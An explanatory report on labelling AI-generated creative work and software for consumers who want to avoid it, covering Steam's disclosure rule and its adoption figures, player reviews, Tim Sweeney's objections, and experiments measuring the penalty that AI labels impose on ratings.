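# Should AI-generated software and art be labelled so that people can avoid them?

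## What a label on AI-made work is for, and where its information comes from

An AI label is a notice that generative AI made all or part of a work, such as a song, picture, book, video, game or other computer program. A reader, listener or buyer can see or hear the label without special tools. Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of existing material and produces new text, images, sound or code, usually in response to a short written request called a prompt.

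In April 2026 the music streaming service Deezer reported that 44% of the new music it received was AI-generated, and Apple Music has said that more than a third of its uploads are entirely AI. IFPI, the record companies' international body, gives both figures in its announcement *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026). Lawmakers have responded, and *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) lists the EU, China and California among the places that now require some marking or disclosure. Stores and social networks have written their own rules, which vary widely.

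### Three reasons to label

The British government announced a labelling taskforce in March 2026. It told Parliament that labels can help consumers understand whether someone used AI to make something, and may also protect against disinformation and harmful deepfakes (realistic fakes of people or events). Musicians' and actors' organisations say labels would also protect people who make things for a living. Each of these purposes calls for a somewhat different label.

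One purpose of a label is to counter deception about real events. A realistic video of a flood that never happened gives people a false belief, which a label can correct. Whether AI drew a cartoon hardly matters for this purpose. YouTube exempts content that is clearly unrealistic or animated, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 social media platforms and their rules as of spring 2025. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 are similar. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that depictions of dragons generally fall outside them.

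Whether AI made something is also a poor guide to whether it misleads people. David Rand, a professor of management science who has studied such labels, told MIT Sloan that much AI-generated content misleads nobody and that much misleading content has nothing to do with AI. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani, 2026) points out that a hidden mark can show that a particular model produced a file, but not whether the message is true. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) separates process-based labels, which concern how someone made the content, from harm-based labels, which concern its potential to mislead.

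A buyer who wants to choose whether to avoid AI-made work needs a process-based label, which shows how the work was made. Someone may want a novel that a person wrote even if a machine's novel would be just as gripping. This is a process preference, meaning a preference about how a product was made that does not depend on how the product performs. In *Generative AI Disclosure tagging*, the administrator leafo (2024) announced a disclosure form for itch.io, an online store for independent games. One commenter below the announcement raised concerns of this kind, asking where the training material came from, whether companies were using AI to cut wages, and how much energy AI consumed. The commenter's objection was not to bad art, since plenty of independent developers make terrible art without AI.

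Large majorities of consumers want to know when AI has been used. Luminate's *Consumers Prefer to Know When Gen AI Is Used* (2026), a round-up by an entertainment-data company, cites one survey in which 93% of US consumers thought film and television companies should tell viewers about AI, and another in which 97% of US gamers wanted some form of disclosure. But not everyone who wants disclosure wants to avoid AI-made work. In an Ipsos survey commissioned by Deezer, 73% supported disclosure when a service recommends AI-generated tracks, 45% wanted filters and 40% would skip such songs entirely, according to a Reuters report quoted in Chorus.fm's *Survey Says Users Want AI-Music Disclosure*.

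How strongly people feel varies with the medium and with age. YouGov's *What do the public think of AI written articles* reports that 72% of people in Britain would be less likely to read an article partly written by AI. But Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage with AI* reports that 40% of Americans would be neither more nor less interested in a game whose characters, settings or dialogue came from AI, and that teenagers aged 13 to 17 were on balance attracted to AI-assisted work in every medium. These are all answers to polls, which may not match what people buy.

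One argument for labels is that they protect human makers. AI models learned from human work, and their outputs may now compete with the people who made it, as the UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* acknowledges. *AI and copyright*, by the British music industry's lobby group UK Music, argues that labels help creators get proper recognition for their contributions. A label doesn't raise makers' incomes by itself, but it can help if buyers see it and choose the human work, or if a platform ties it to rules about earnings. Medium, Pixiv and Reddit all barred users from earning on AI-generated content in the rules that *Governance of AI-Generated Content* examined. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backs the record industry's new labels and calls transparency "only the beginning".

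The main subject here is labelling that lets buyers choose whether to avoid AI-made work. Deepfakes and artists' pay come up where they are relevant to that choice.

### Why a notice is not enough

People see a notice on a product page only after they have found the product. Someone who wants to avoid all AI-generated pictures would have to open each picture's page to check it. That person needs a filter that hides labelled works from search results, feeds or store pages. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) argue in *Understanding AI transparency* that labels meant to give people control leave the whole burden on the user unless there is some way to filter or opt out.

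In spring 2025, only four of the 40 platforms in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* offered or planned any control over the amount of AI content in a feed: DeviantArt, Medium, Pinterest and Pixiv. Pixiv, a site for illustrators, let users hide AI-generated work from search results. Other controls are weaker. In *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025), TikTok announced a test of a setting to see less AI content, but said it did not intend to remove such content from feeds entirely. Social Media Today noted that Pinterest's setting works only where its system can determine that AI made the picture.

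A filter also needs to be more accurate than a notice. If a shop puts an AI notice on a human painting by mistake, the painter can see it and complain, and a customer can look at the painting and doubt the notice. If a filter hides the painting, the customers who would have wanted it most never learn that it exists.

### From AI-assisted to AI-generated

A work, or part of one, is AI-generated if an AI system produced its final content. It is AI-assisted if a person made the final content and used AI for ideas, correction or other help. Many uses of AI fall between getting advice from a chatbot and generating a finished product from a single prompt. A picture of a lighthouse and a small program that renames holiday photographs by date can illustrate this range.

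| Use of AI | The picture | The program |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | An illustrator asks a chatbot for ideas about composition, then paints everything herself | A programmer asks a chatbot what an error message means, then writes the correction himself |
| One part generated | She paints the lighthouse and has an image generator fill in the sky | He writes the program but pastes in one function from a chatbot |
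| Generated, then reworked | The generator makes the whole picture and she repaints much of it | The chatbot writes the whole program and he rewrites much of it |
| Generated from a prompt | She types one sentence and publishes the result | He types one sentence and publishes the result |

Nearly everyone would call the last row AI-generated, but the rows above it are harder to classify. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has the strictest rule and bans even AI-assisted content from its posts. On itch.io, asking ChatGPT a question solely to inform yourself does not count, leafo told a developer, but inserting code that it generated does. Under that rule, the whole program needs an AI tag if it contains the pasted function.

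Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, the rules of Amazon's self-publishing service, class the reworked picture as "AI-generated" even after "substantial edits" and require the author to declare it to Amazon. If a person created the content and AI only refined or corrected it, Amazon calls it AI-assisted and doesn't require a declaration. The generated sky is harder to classify, because the tool created part of the image but the illustrator could also say that it improved hers.

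Pixiv has a much higher threshold and counts a work as AI-generated only if AI carried out all or most of the production process. The sky needs no label there, and the repainted lighthouse might not need one either. DeviantArt, another art site, exempts a picture with a "small, insignificant" AI component if the artist made its main focus. TikTok's definition is broader and covers anything that machine learning has generated or modified, but the company requires users to label only realistic content.

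"AI-assisted" means different things in music and on Amazon. The record industry uses the label for recordings in which people performed the lead vocal and primary instruments while generative AI supplied some other expressive elements, much like the painting with the generated sky. Amazon uses the term for a book that a person created. The music labels also exclude lyrics and composition for now, so a singer who performs a chatbot's song in her own voice would need no label. Official categories leave gaps too. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) describes a March 2026 draft of the EU's code of practice that had one icon for content that AI generated entirely and another for existing human content that AI had partly altered. A picture that a generator made and a person then repainted seems to fit neither category.

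How much AI use should require a label depends on who is using the label. A low threshold suits people who want to avoid AI entirely, but it can put the label on so many works that it no longer distinguishes between them; one developer on itch.io predicted that most games would carry it if everyone were honest about code. It can also mislead, since people tend to read a plain "AI-generated" label as meaning that AI made the whole work, according to Helberger and colleagues. A high threshold avoids both problems but leaves works with smaller AI-generated parts, such as a sky, unlabelled. itch.io partly addresses this by asking separately about graphics, sound, text and code, which suits buyers who object to AI art but don't mind AI code.

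### Programs that AI wrote and programs that contain AI

Unlike "AI painting", "AI software" can mean two things. It can be a program that contains AI, such as a chess program with an AI opponent, even if a person typed every line. It can also be a program that AI wrote, such as a chatbot-written calculator with no AI in it. A label for AI-made software applies only to the calculator.

itch.io's *Content creator quality guidelines* handle the easy part of this. Developers need not tag traditional game AI, such as the routines by which characters find their way around a map or enemies choose their moves, because these are self-contained algorithms that do not draw on large external datasets. The harder case is a game that calls a language model while someone is playing. One developer in the itch.io discussion had built a story game of this sort, in which AI models tailor the plot to the player's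 choices. Suppose a person wrote all of its code. A player who objects to AI's energy use or its training data still has reason to avoid it, perhaps more reason than with the calculator, while a player who cares about the programmer's craft has none. One tick-box can't serve them both.

A program also comes with material other than code, such as documentation. In the thread *Add an "ai-assisted" tag or something similar, especially for Resources people make*, on the forum of the game engine Godot, users disagreed about add-ons with AI-written documentation. One thought that any use of AI should be labelled, but that developers should be able to specify where they used it, because generated code is a much bigger issue than generated documentation. Another replied that generated documentation would probably be poor and miss important details.

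### Where the information comes from

Most people cannot reliably tell AI-made work from human work by looking or listening. Search Engine Journal reported a Pew Research Center survey of 5,000 US adults in which 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell AI content from human content, and 12% felt confident that they could. In the Deezer survey, 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. The information on a label therefore has to come from one of three other sources.

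The simplest source is self-declaration, the maker's or seller's own statement about whether and how they used AI. It works for any medium and can cover uses of AI that leave no trace in the finished work. It needs an honest maker who understands the question, and a store or platform willing to punish lies. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on credits in social media feeds, classes self-declared labels among the signals whose reliability depends on social enforcement. That enforcement is often weak. Of the 14 platforms with disclosure rules in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, five threatened penalties for users who repeatedly ignored them. Makers and sellers also have an incentive not to declare AI use, because they have the most to lose from a label.

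A machine-readable mark is a signal in or attached to a file that software can read and people usually cannot see. It may be provenance metadata, which is a signed record of how someone made and edited the file, or a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the content itself. The maker doesn't have to disclose anything, but the AI company must add the mark, editing software must leave it intact, and the platform must read it and show a label. One of these steps often fails. In September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried detectable marks, yet the platforms labelled only 36 of 59 uploads and stripped most of the marks from the files.

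Detectors need the least cooperation, because a platform can run one on everything it receives without asking anybody. A detector is software that estimates whether AI made a work, either from the content alone or with the help of a watermark. The platform must be willing to run it and to admit mistakes, since every detector will produce some false positives, which are human-made works wrongly identified as AI-generated. In spring 2025, thirteen platforms said that they applied AI labels automatically, and only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal against a wrong one. Platforms can also combine methods, as TikTok does with creators' labels, metadata and its own detection models.

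### Four questions for every case

We can examine any labelling scheme by asking what counts as AI-made, who supplies the information, who checks it, and whether users can filter by it.

Itch.io's label covers any generative AI material that ends up in a project, including code. The maker supplies the information, but is required to do so only for publicly listed assets, free or paid. Assets are the ready-made graphics, sounds and other parts that developers put into their own games. PC Gamer's *Indie distribution platform Itch.io now requires asset creators to disclose the use* reported that the store singled them out because one undisclosed item can spread into many other people's work. Leafo expected to rely largely on user reports to check the tags, with removal from the store's listings as the penalty for false ones.

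Answering the AI question is voluntary, so some projects have neither an AI tag nor a "No AI" tag. A project gets the "No AI" tag only if its maker has filled in the form and answered no. Hiding games with an AI tag therefore leaves in every game whose maker didn't answer. Browsing only "No AI" games removes all of these, including the ones made by humans.

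## Steam: a game store that makes developers disclose AI-generated content

The American company Valve runs Steam, an online store for computer games. Valve requires every developer who submits a game to say whether it contains AI-generated content, whereas itch.io lets most makers leave that question blank. Steam shows customers much of the developer's answer. The rule dates from January 2024, so there is now almost three years of evidence on how many developers disclose AI use, how players respond, and where the definition of AI-generated content causes problems.

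### A rule that let AI games into the store

Valve announced the rule on 10 January 2024, according to Wiggin's *Valve announces AI policy*, a law firm's summary. Valve had earlier described its review process as a reflection of copyright law, and PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI* quotes the company as saying that the change would let it release "the vast majority of games" that use AI. Developers who used AI got easier access to the store but had to describe how they had used it. Helping people avoid AI was not the rule's main purpose, but others immediately saw that it could do so. GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI content on Steam* (2024) told readers who planned to avoid AI games that they would now have a clear way to spot them.

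Developers give the description in a questionnaire that also covers violence and sex. *Content Survey*, Valve's instructions for filling it in, divides AI content into two kinds. Pre-generated content is anything a developer makes with the help of AI tools during development, such as a tavern sign from an image generator. Live-generated content is anything AI creates while the game runs, such as an innkeeper's replies to whatever the player types.

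Valve's reviewers can check AI-generated art that ships with a game, such as a tavern sign, before the game goes on sale. Like hand-painted art, it must not be illegal or infringe anyone's rights. Reviewers can't check in advance what AI will generate during play, such as an innkeeper's dialogue, so Valve asks developers to describe the guardrails that stop the AI from producing anything illegal. Players can report failures through a button in the Steam overlay, a panel that opens on top of a running game. Valve refuses adult-only sexual content if AI generates it live.

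The split also helps buyers who object mainly to AI that runs during play. If the developer has described both uses properly, these buyers can tell live generation from content made with AI beforehand.

### "Consumed by players"

The 2024 definition of pre-generated content listed code alongside art and sound, which became awkward as AI tools spread through ordinary software. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* repeats questions from the writer Tyler Wilde about whether it counts if an artist used Photoshop's generative fill on concept art that the public would never see, or if someone in marketing used ChatGPT to make a spreadsheet.

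In January 2026 Valve rewrote its AI disclosure form, a change posted by Simon Carless, founder of the games research company GameDiscoverCo. GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* quotes the new wording. The form now focuses on AI-generated content that ships with the game "and is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound, narrative and localisation (translation and adaptation for other countries), rather than on "efficiency gains" from AI-powered development tools. It also covers the store page, community assets and marketing materials.

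Under this rule, Wilde's concept art and spreadsheet need no disclosure, because neither reaches a player. The rule also settles most of the lighthouse examples. An illustrator who has an image generator fill in the sky must disclose it if the picture goes into a game, however small the sky is. A programmer who pastes in a function from a chatbot need not, and the same seems to hold if the chatbot wrote the whole program. "Not the focus" is a vague exemption, and code does ship with a game, but the games press has read the new wording as leaving coding tools out. A buyer who objects to AI-written code therefore can't tell from a Steam page whether a game contains any. On itch.io, they could look for a separate tag for code.

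Other cases are still unclear. Suppose a studio reissues an old game and uses AI to sharpen the original artwork. A person drew the pictures, but software supplied the detail that players now see, so two honest developers could answer Valve's question differently. The exemption for concept art is also easy to stretch. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) quotes a player's review of a game whose developer had declared using AI pictures only as references and inspiration. The reviewer had found hands with three fingers in the finished game.

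Valve also sets no minimum amount of AI content for disclosure. A game with one AI-made texture gets a notice under the same heading as a game built almost entirely from generated assets, and buyers have to rely on the developer's description to tell them apart. Bazzaz and Cooper cite a study by Zhang of 584 such descriptions from games released in 2024. The descriptions ranged from a single vague phrase to detailed explanations, and voices, pictures and translation were among the most common uses of AI.

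Many people who make games would prefer a different threshold. In a March 2026 survey by the trade publication GamesIndustry.biz, 88.4% of industry workers supported disclosure, but close to half disagreed with limiting it to what players consume (reported in Chen, 2026, *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews*).

### What Valve's reviewers can check

The developer's statement appears on the game's store page in a section called "AI Generated Content Disclosure", according to VGC's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*. VGC describes these disclosures as both required and voluntary, which is fair because the rule depends on the developer's honesty.

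Valve checks AI disclosures when it reviews games before release. On 3 November 2026, it announced that these reviews were taking up to 12 business days and described what its reviewers look at. The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) summarises the criteria: whether the store page is clear, whether the game matches it, and whether the developer has properly disclosed sensitive content, including AI use.

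Valve's *Review Process*, a guide for developers, describes how Valve reviews games. A reviewer installs the game on a freshly wiped machine, starts it as a customer would, and plays it while comparing it with the store page. Reviewers also confirm that every listed language is available and that saved games carry over between two computers. They can check all of this by playing the game, but playing it usually won't show them whether a person painted the forest in the background. The guide advises developers to complete the AI part of the survey, but doesn't mention an AI detector or any request for sketches or working files.

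A reviewer can still catch careless omissions, such as an innkeeper whose dialogue is generated live in a game whose developer declared no live generation. Well-made AI art is much harder to spot, and reviewers have little time to look for it because Steam releases so many games: 5,253 in November 2026, or about 175 a day. The check also happens mainly before release. A developer who adds AI art in an update after approval has to contact Steam Support to change the survey.

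Players do some of the remaining checking. Bazzaz and Cooper found reviewers comparing developers' statements with what they saw in the game. One reviewer used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to show that a developer had falsely claimed to have always been open about AI.

Steam has no filter for AI content, as McFerran (2026) reports in *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'*. Valve would not need to build much to add one. The questionnaire that asks developers about AI also asks about mature content, and Valve already uses the mature-content answers, but not the AI ones, to adjust how a game appears to customers with different preferences. Outside databases offer a partial substitute. SteamDB, which tracks Steam's store data, tags games that have a disclosure, and GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* links to a list of them.

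The Epic Games Store, a rival to Steam, showed no comparable disclosure in November 2025, according to the Dispute Index. In November 2026, McFerran reports, itch.io announced an AI filter, and its administrators were removing low-quality AI games. Steam has no such filter, though it requires every developer to answer a question about AI use that itch.io lets most makers skip.

### Half of new games

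The share of new Steam games carrying an AI disclosure rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 26.4% in October 2025 and 49.9% in October 2026. These figures come from a Reddit user called ploz, who analysed more than 63,000 games released since the rule began, and many news sites repeated them. Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026) cites SteamDB's count of 2,790 games with a disclosure in November 2026, or about 53% of that month's releases.

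The counting itself looks sound. GaugeDB has checked the store pages of more than 141,000 released games and found an AI disclosure on 41.0% of those released so far in 2026, close to Ploz's figure of 40.1% for the year up to October. GaugeDB's figures for 2025 and 2024 are 20.1% and 11.2%.

Bazzaz and Cooper put the share at 10.3% for 2025, about half of GaugeDB's figure. Their catalogue probably includes unreleased games, since its 158,899 entries outnumber all the released games GaugeDB lists even now. VGC repeated an estimate that nearly 8,000 games released in the first half of 2025 disclosed AI-generated content, which is hard to believe because GaugeDB finds 3,891 for the whole year.

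These figures count only what developers disclosed. The share can rise because more games contain AI-generated content or because more developers disclose it, and nobody has separated the two. But the share nearly doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, even though Valve narrowed the definition in January 2026, which should have lowered the share if it had any effect. Developers would have to have become much more honest for this to have happened without a large increase in AI art, sound and text.

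The number of games is also growing quickly. Steam had almost 1,500 more releases in November 2026 than in October, when it had 3,765. Based on ploz's October percentage and SteamDB's totals, about 900 of the additional games disclosed AI and about 600 did not. A buyer who avoided every game that disclosed AI would therefore still have had more new games to choose from in November than in October.

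### What players' reviews can tell us

Steam customers can review a game and say whether they recommend it. Bazzaz and Cooper used these reviews to compare games that disclose their use of generative AI with games that use procedural generation, an older technique in which a program builds levels or landscapes from rules that designers wrote. *No Man's Sky*, a space exploration game, has 18 quintillion planets made this way. Players have largely accepted procedural generation, and some genres depend on it.

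The researchers collected 508,192 English-language reviews, about a third of them from 5,970 games with AI disclosures and the rest from 5,186 games with the procedural tag. Reviewers recommended the AI games 68.4% of the time and the procedural games 86.3% of the time. The gap was similar when software was used to rate the tone of the text.

Disclosed AI games are more often free and more often unfinished, and people review them after less play, so Bazzaz and Cooper adjusted for all three. After adjustment, the odds of a recommendation (positive reviews divided by negative ones) were 0.63 times as high for disclosed AI games as for procedural games. If 87 of 100 reviews of a procedural game are positive, the odds are 87 to 13, or about 6.7. Multiplying by 0.63 gives odds of about 4.2, or about 81 positive reviews out of 100, for a comparable AI game.

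That figure seems to be the penalty for paid games only, because the statistical model has an additional term for free games with AI. Reviewers recommended paid AI games 78.9% of the time, 8 points less than paid procedural games. They recommended free AI games 50.1% of the time and free procedural games 83.1%, a gap of 33 points. Free AI games contribute far more than their share to the overall difference. The gap was also much larger for action games (27.5 points) than for simulations (1.6 points).

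These results cannot show how the notice itself affects a game's reception. Every game in the AI group had both AI content and a notice, so reviewers may have been reacting to the notice, to flaws in the AI content such as strange hands or robotic voices, or to a dull, rushed game. The groups were also formed differently, because developers declare AI use themselves, even for games that almost nobody plays, while a game gets the procedural tag only if enough interested players vote for it. Isolating the notice's effect would require showing the same game to some people with the notice and to others without it, as controlled experiments on labels do.

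Open hostility to AI doesn't seem to explain most of the gap, since only 4.7% of reviews of the AI games in the paper mentioned AI explicitly. Those reviews were much harsher, with 49.5% recommending the game, but leaving them out would raise the overall rate only from 68.4% to about 69.3%, still 17 points below procedural games. Bazzaz and Cooper think the explicit complaints reflect a wider attitude, shared by players who don't mention AI. They may be right, but it may also be that many of these games just aren't very good.

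Selection bias could also hide an effect. Someone who refuses to buy AI games reads the notice and leaves, usually without ever reviewing the game. A notice could therefore greatly reduce a game's sales without changing its rating, and could even improve the rating by keeping away the people most likely to object.

*Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) comes closer to the comparison we want. It compares games with and without a disclosure that are in similar categories and have similar numbers of reviews. Words such as "AI", "ChatGPT", "stolen", "soulless" and "lazy" appeared in 22.3% of negative reviews of games with a disclosure and 17.2% of those of games without one. Several of these words could describe any bad game, which probably explains why the second figure is so high.

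The difference is about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.0 to 12.9. The interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with a moderate increase in such criticism but also with no increase. It is wide because Wiesinger and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling whole games, and only 19 games without a disclosure had enough negative reviews to include. Resampling games was sensible because reviews of the same game are not independent judgments of AI. The share of negative reviews with at least one of the words differed more (24.3% against 14.4%), but the researchers give no interval for that difference. They make no causal claim.

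In a third study, *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, Madanamootoo and Alla (2026) report that the median AI-disclosing game in their sample had 85.9% positive reviews, which they call typical of the Steam catalogue. Both co-founded AI companies, and Madanamootoo's sells production planning to game developers. Their figure does not directly contradict Bazzaz and Cooper's 68.4%, which is a pooled percentage and so gives the most weight to games with the most reviews, whereas a median counts every game equally. The studies also use different comparison groups, and the average Steam game may have a less devoted audience than the average procedural game.

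The written reviews are better evidence on the narrower question of whether players care how a game is made, and they show that some do. Bazzaz and Cooper read 600 reviews that mentioned AI, deliberately choosing more negative ones, and found players who enjoyed a game but refused to recommend it. One called a game close to perfect but felt morally wrong playing it because some of the set dressing was AI art. Others said they would accept worse art if a person had made it. A few had the opposite complaint and asked why a developer had left in a bad translation that AI could have fixed in two hours.

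### Tim Sweeney's objections

Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, is the best-known critic of Steam's notices. He has a commercial interest, though his arguments still need an answer. Epic runs a rival store and makes Unreal Engine, a widely used toolkit for building games that now has its own AI assistant.

According to the Dispute Index, Sweeney wrote on X in November 2025 that tagging games for AI is pointless in a store, since almost every game made from now on will involve it. Bazzaz and Cooper describe a related comparison, that singling out AI is as arbitrary as making developers disclose their engine or programming language. In a June 2026 interview with PC Gamer, Sweeney called Valve's requirement irresponsible and said it makes it much harder for developers to succeed.

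The Dispute Index records two replies. The composer Joris de Man said that gamers have a right to know, and the game developer Mike Bithell called the case for less-informed customers "a wild stance". Both argue that customers are entitled to the information however common AI becomes, and neither disputes Sweeney's prediction about AI. Industry workers in the GamesIndustry.biz survey overwhelmingly agreed that developers should disclose AI-generated content.

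The comparison with game engines is weak. Few customers choose games by programming language, and nobody gives a thumbs-down to a game they love because it was written in C++, but some do so because it contains AI art. A store has more reason to display a fact that changes what its customers want to buy.

The claim about developers' sales is harder to judge. The notice mostly affects small studios. Chen reports that independent developers account for most of the increase in disclosures, and that games with more than 1,000 reviews are less likely to have one. Paid AI games in Bazzaz and Cooper's data cost $10.23 on average, compared with $14.70 for procedural games. Without AI voices, a developer working alone might realistically have to release a game with no voice acting.

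But no study has measured how many sales developers lose because of a notice, and not every lost sale would be unfair. If the notice stops a customer who doesn't want AI art from buying a game, it has worked as intended, because without it the developer would be selling to someone who would have refused had they known. The complaint is much stronger when a customer sees the heading, assumes that AI made the whole game and passes over one with a single generated texture. Valve could reduce that harm by keeping the disclosure but asking how much of each kind of content is AI-generated. Small developers who pay artists are also trying to be noticed among 5,253 releases a month, and they lose a selling point if customers can't tell their games apart from the rest.

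Whether the prediction that AI will be everywhere comes true depends on what counts as using it. If coding assistants counted, Sweeney might soon be right, but Valve's January 2026 rewrite avoids that problem by excluding them. Even under this narrower definition, more than half of new games now have a notice. If the share reached 95%, a notice would be no surprise, but customers who want to avoid AI would need a filter more than ever, because they would be looking for one game in twenty.

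### What a filter would leave behind

Such a filter would work only if developers were honest, and honesty matters more as AI spreads. If 70 of 100 new games contained AI-generated content and 53 of those disclosed it, the filter would hide the 53 and leave 47, of which 17 (36%) would still contain AI-generated content. The 53 matches the share of new Steam games that disclosed AI-generated content in November, but the 70 is invented, because nobody knows how many developers don't disclose it.

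A customer who picks a game at random from all 100 has a 70% chance of getting AI content, so the filter roughly halves the risk. It also hides none of the 30 games without AI, because developers have little reason to declare AI that they didn't use. The mistakes of a filter based on self-declaration are therefore mostly failures to hide AI content, whereas a detector can also hide work made without AI.

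If a share *a* of games contains AI content and a share *d* of their developers disclose it, then among games with no disclosure, the share that contain AI content is *a*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ad*). In the table, *d* stays at about 76%, as in the example, and only *a* changes.

| Games with AI content, out of 100 | Games that disclose it | Games left after filtering | Remaining games that contain AI |
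|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 | 77 | 7 (9%) |
| 70 | 53 | 47 | 17 (36%) |
| 95 | 72 | 28 | 23 (82%) |

When few games contain AI, a filter works well even if a quarter of the developers who should disclose it do not. When nearly every game contains AI, the same disclosure rate means that most of the games left after filtering are undisclosed AI games. This is a better argument for Sweeney's conclusion than the one he gives. Buyers could still learn from a label that a game contains AI, but they could infer very little from its absence. Better enforcement would only partly solve this. If 90 of the 95 developers disclosed, half of the ten remaining games would still contain AI.

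A customer in that position would do better to look for developers who publicly state that they used no AI, as makers on itch.io can with the "No AI" tag. Some would lie, but a false public statement is riskier than saying nothing, and players have gone through old web pages to expose one. Steam's developers already answer yes or no on Valve's form, but the store page shows a notice only if they answer "yes", so customers cannot see or search for a "no".

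## Experiments: how a label changes the way people judge the same work

Steam's reviews can't show whether players dislike AI content or the notice about it. Psychologists separate the two by giving everyone the same story, telling a random half that a person wrote it and the other half that AI did, and comparing the ratings. The random split should make the groups alike in every other way, so a difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the label.

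These experiments can't show whether AI work is worse than human work, because people judge the same work under different labels. Manav Raj, a management researcher who ran 16 such experiments with his team, makes this point in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

These experiments also provide little evidence about how many people would refuse to look at a labelled work, because they measure how a label changes the opinions of people who have already looked. Participants get paid to read what the researchers give them, usually one short piece with the author's name directly above it. A shopper may never notice the label, or may notice it and leave without opening the book.

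### Stories, poems and paintings

Some early studies used paintings and music. In experiments described in PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023), people felt less awe at works with an AI label. In one experiment, the whole difference came from people who believed creativity is uniquely human. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, later pooled dozens of results and found that knowing AI was involved had small negative effects on what people perceived and felt, and a moderate negative effect on the meaning they found in the work.

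In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments on creative writing, run with 27,000 participants from March 2023 to June 2024. Disclosing AI use lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The team tried changing the story's perspective, giving the AI human traits and presenting the work as a collaboration between a person and AI, but none of these reliably reduced the penalty. This suggests that a milder "AI-assisted" label may not protect makers who used AI for only part of a work from the penalty.

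Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured behaviour as well as opinion. They had GPT-4 write a story in the style of Jason Brown, an American author, and gave it to 654 people. Half believed that Brown had written it, and half learned that ChatGPT had. The AI group rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, which would put its average reader at about the 39th percentile of the other group. Halfway through the story, the researchers stopped and asked people how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, or how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. The two groups offered almost the same amounts and had spent about the same time reading.

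Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 retell the incident in the same 30 styles. Each of 556 people read five pairs of passages, one by Queneau and one by GPT-4, and chose the passage that better matched a given style, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech. Some saw no authors' names, some saw the correct names, and some saw the names swapped.

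| Names shown | Share of choices that went to the AI passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

Without names, people slightly preferred the AI passages. Correct names removed that preference, and swapped names strengthened it. Preference for the AI passages was 13.7 percentage points higher with swapped names than with correct ones.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for crediting a story to AI. They analysed ratings from 254 people, who each read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One group saw the story credited to Claude, another saw it credited to a fictitious "J. Taylor", and a third saw no author line. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 for stories credited to J. Taylor, 4.52 for those credited to Claude and 4.37 for those with no author line.

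None of these differences is statistically significant, but Todasco and Cesare say their study was too small to detect a small effect, though it could have detected a medium one. The gap between J. Taylor and Claude is about 4%, not far below the 6.2% in the much larger series by Raj and colleagues. The published averages imply a margin of error of roughly 0.44 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from a penalty of 0.64 points to a bonus of 0.24. The result is good evidence against a large penalty for very short fiction, and it hardly conflicts with the other studies.

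### Why the penalty varies

Sample size explains some of the disagreement, and the kind of work and what people have to judge about it probably explain some more. Labels on news and other factual articles have lowered perceived accuracy or quality in some experiments and made no significant difference in others. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) attributes part of this to samples of volunteers, who may react differently from one study to the next, and instead uses a probability sample of British adults. For paintings, Zhang, Huang and colleagues report in *Will people embrace AI art?* that the bias diminished when they replaced artistic criteria with objective, scientific ones.

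A popular explanation is that people often value things more if they think somebody worked hard on them, and an AI label suggests that nobody did. Todasco and Cesare asked readers how long the author had spent on the story. For the same 200 words, the typical guess was 148 minutes for J. Taylor and 6 minutes for Claude. Readers who guessed longer times enjoyed the story more, even among those who knew it came from Claude.

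That correlation doesn't prove that effort causes enjoyment, since people who love a story may conclude that it took a long time to write. Zhang and colleagues tried to change perceived effort directly. They made up an AI called SuperPainter that supposedly needs 30 to 40 minutes for each picture, and had 60 students rate paintings attributed to SuperPainter, an ordinary AI and human artists. Ratings rose with perceived effort. But the students had also read that SuperPainter took four years and 500 million yuan to develop, so they may simply have expected better pictures from it. And if effort were all that mattered, the enormous gap in guessed time that Todasco and Cesare found should have produced a clearer gap in ratings.

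Attitudes to AI may explain why it did not. In the same experiment, people who liked AI were much more willing to recommend the story under Claude's name, while those who disliked AI preferred it under J. Taylor's. The average hides this difference, which is probably the study's most important result for labelling, because a label that barely changes the average rating can still matter a great deal to people who want to avoid AI work.

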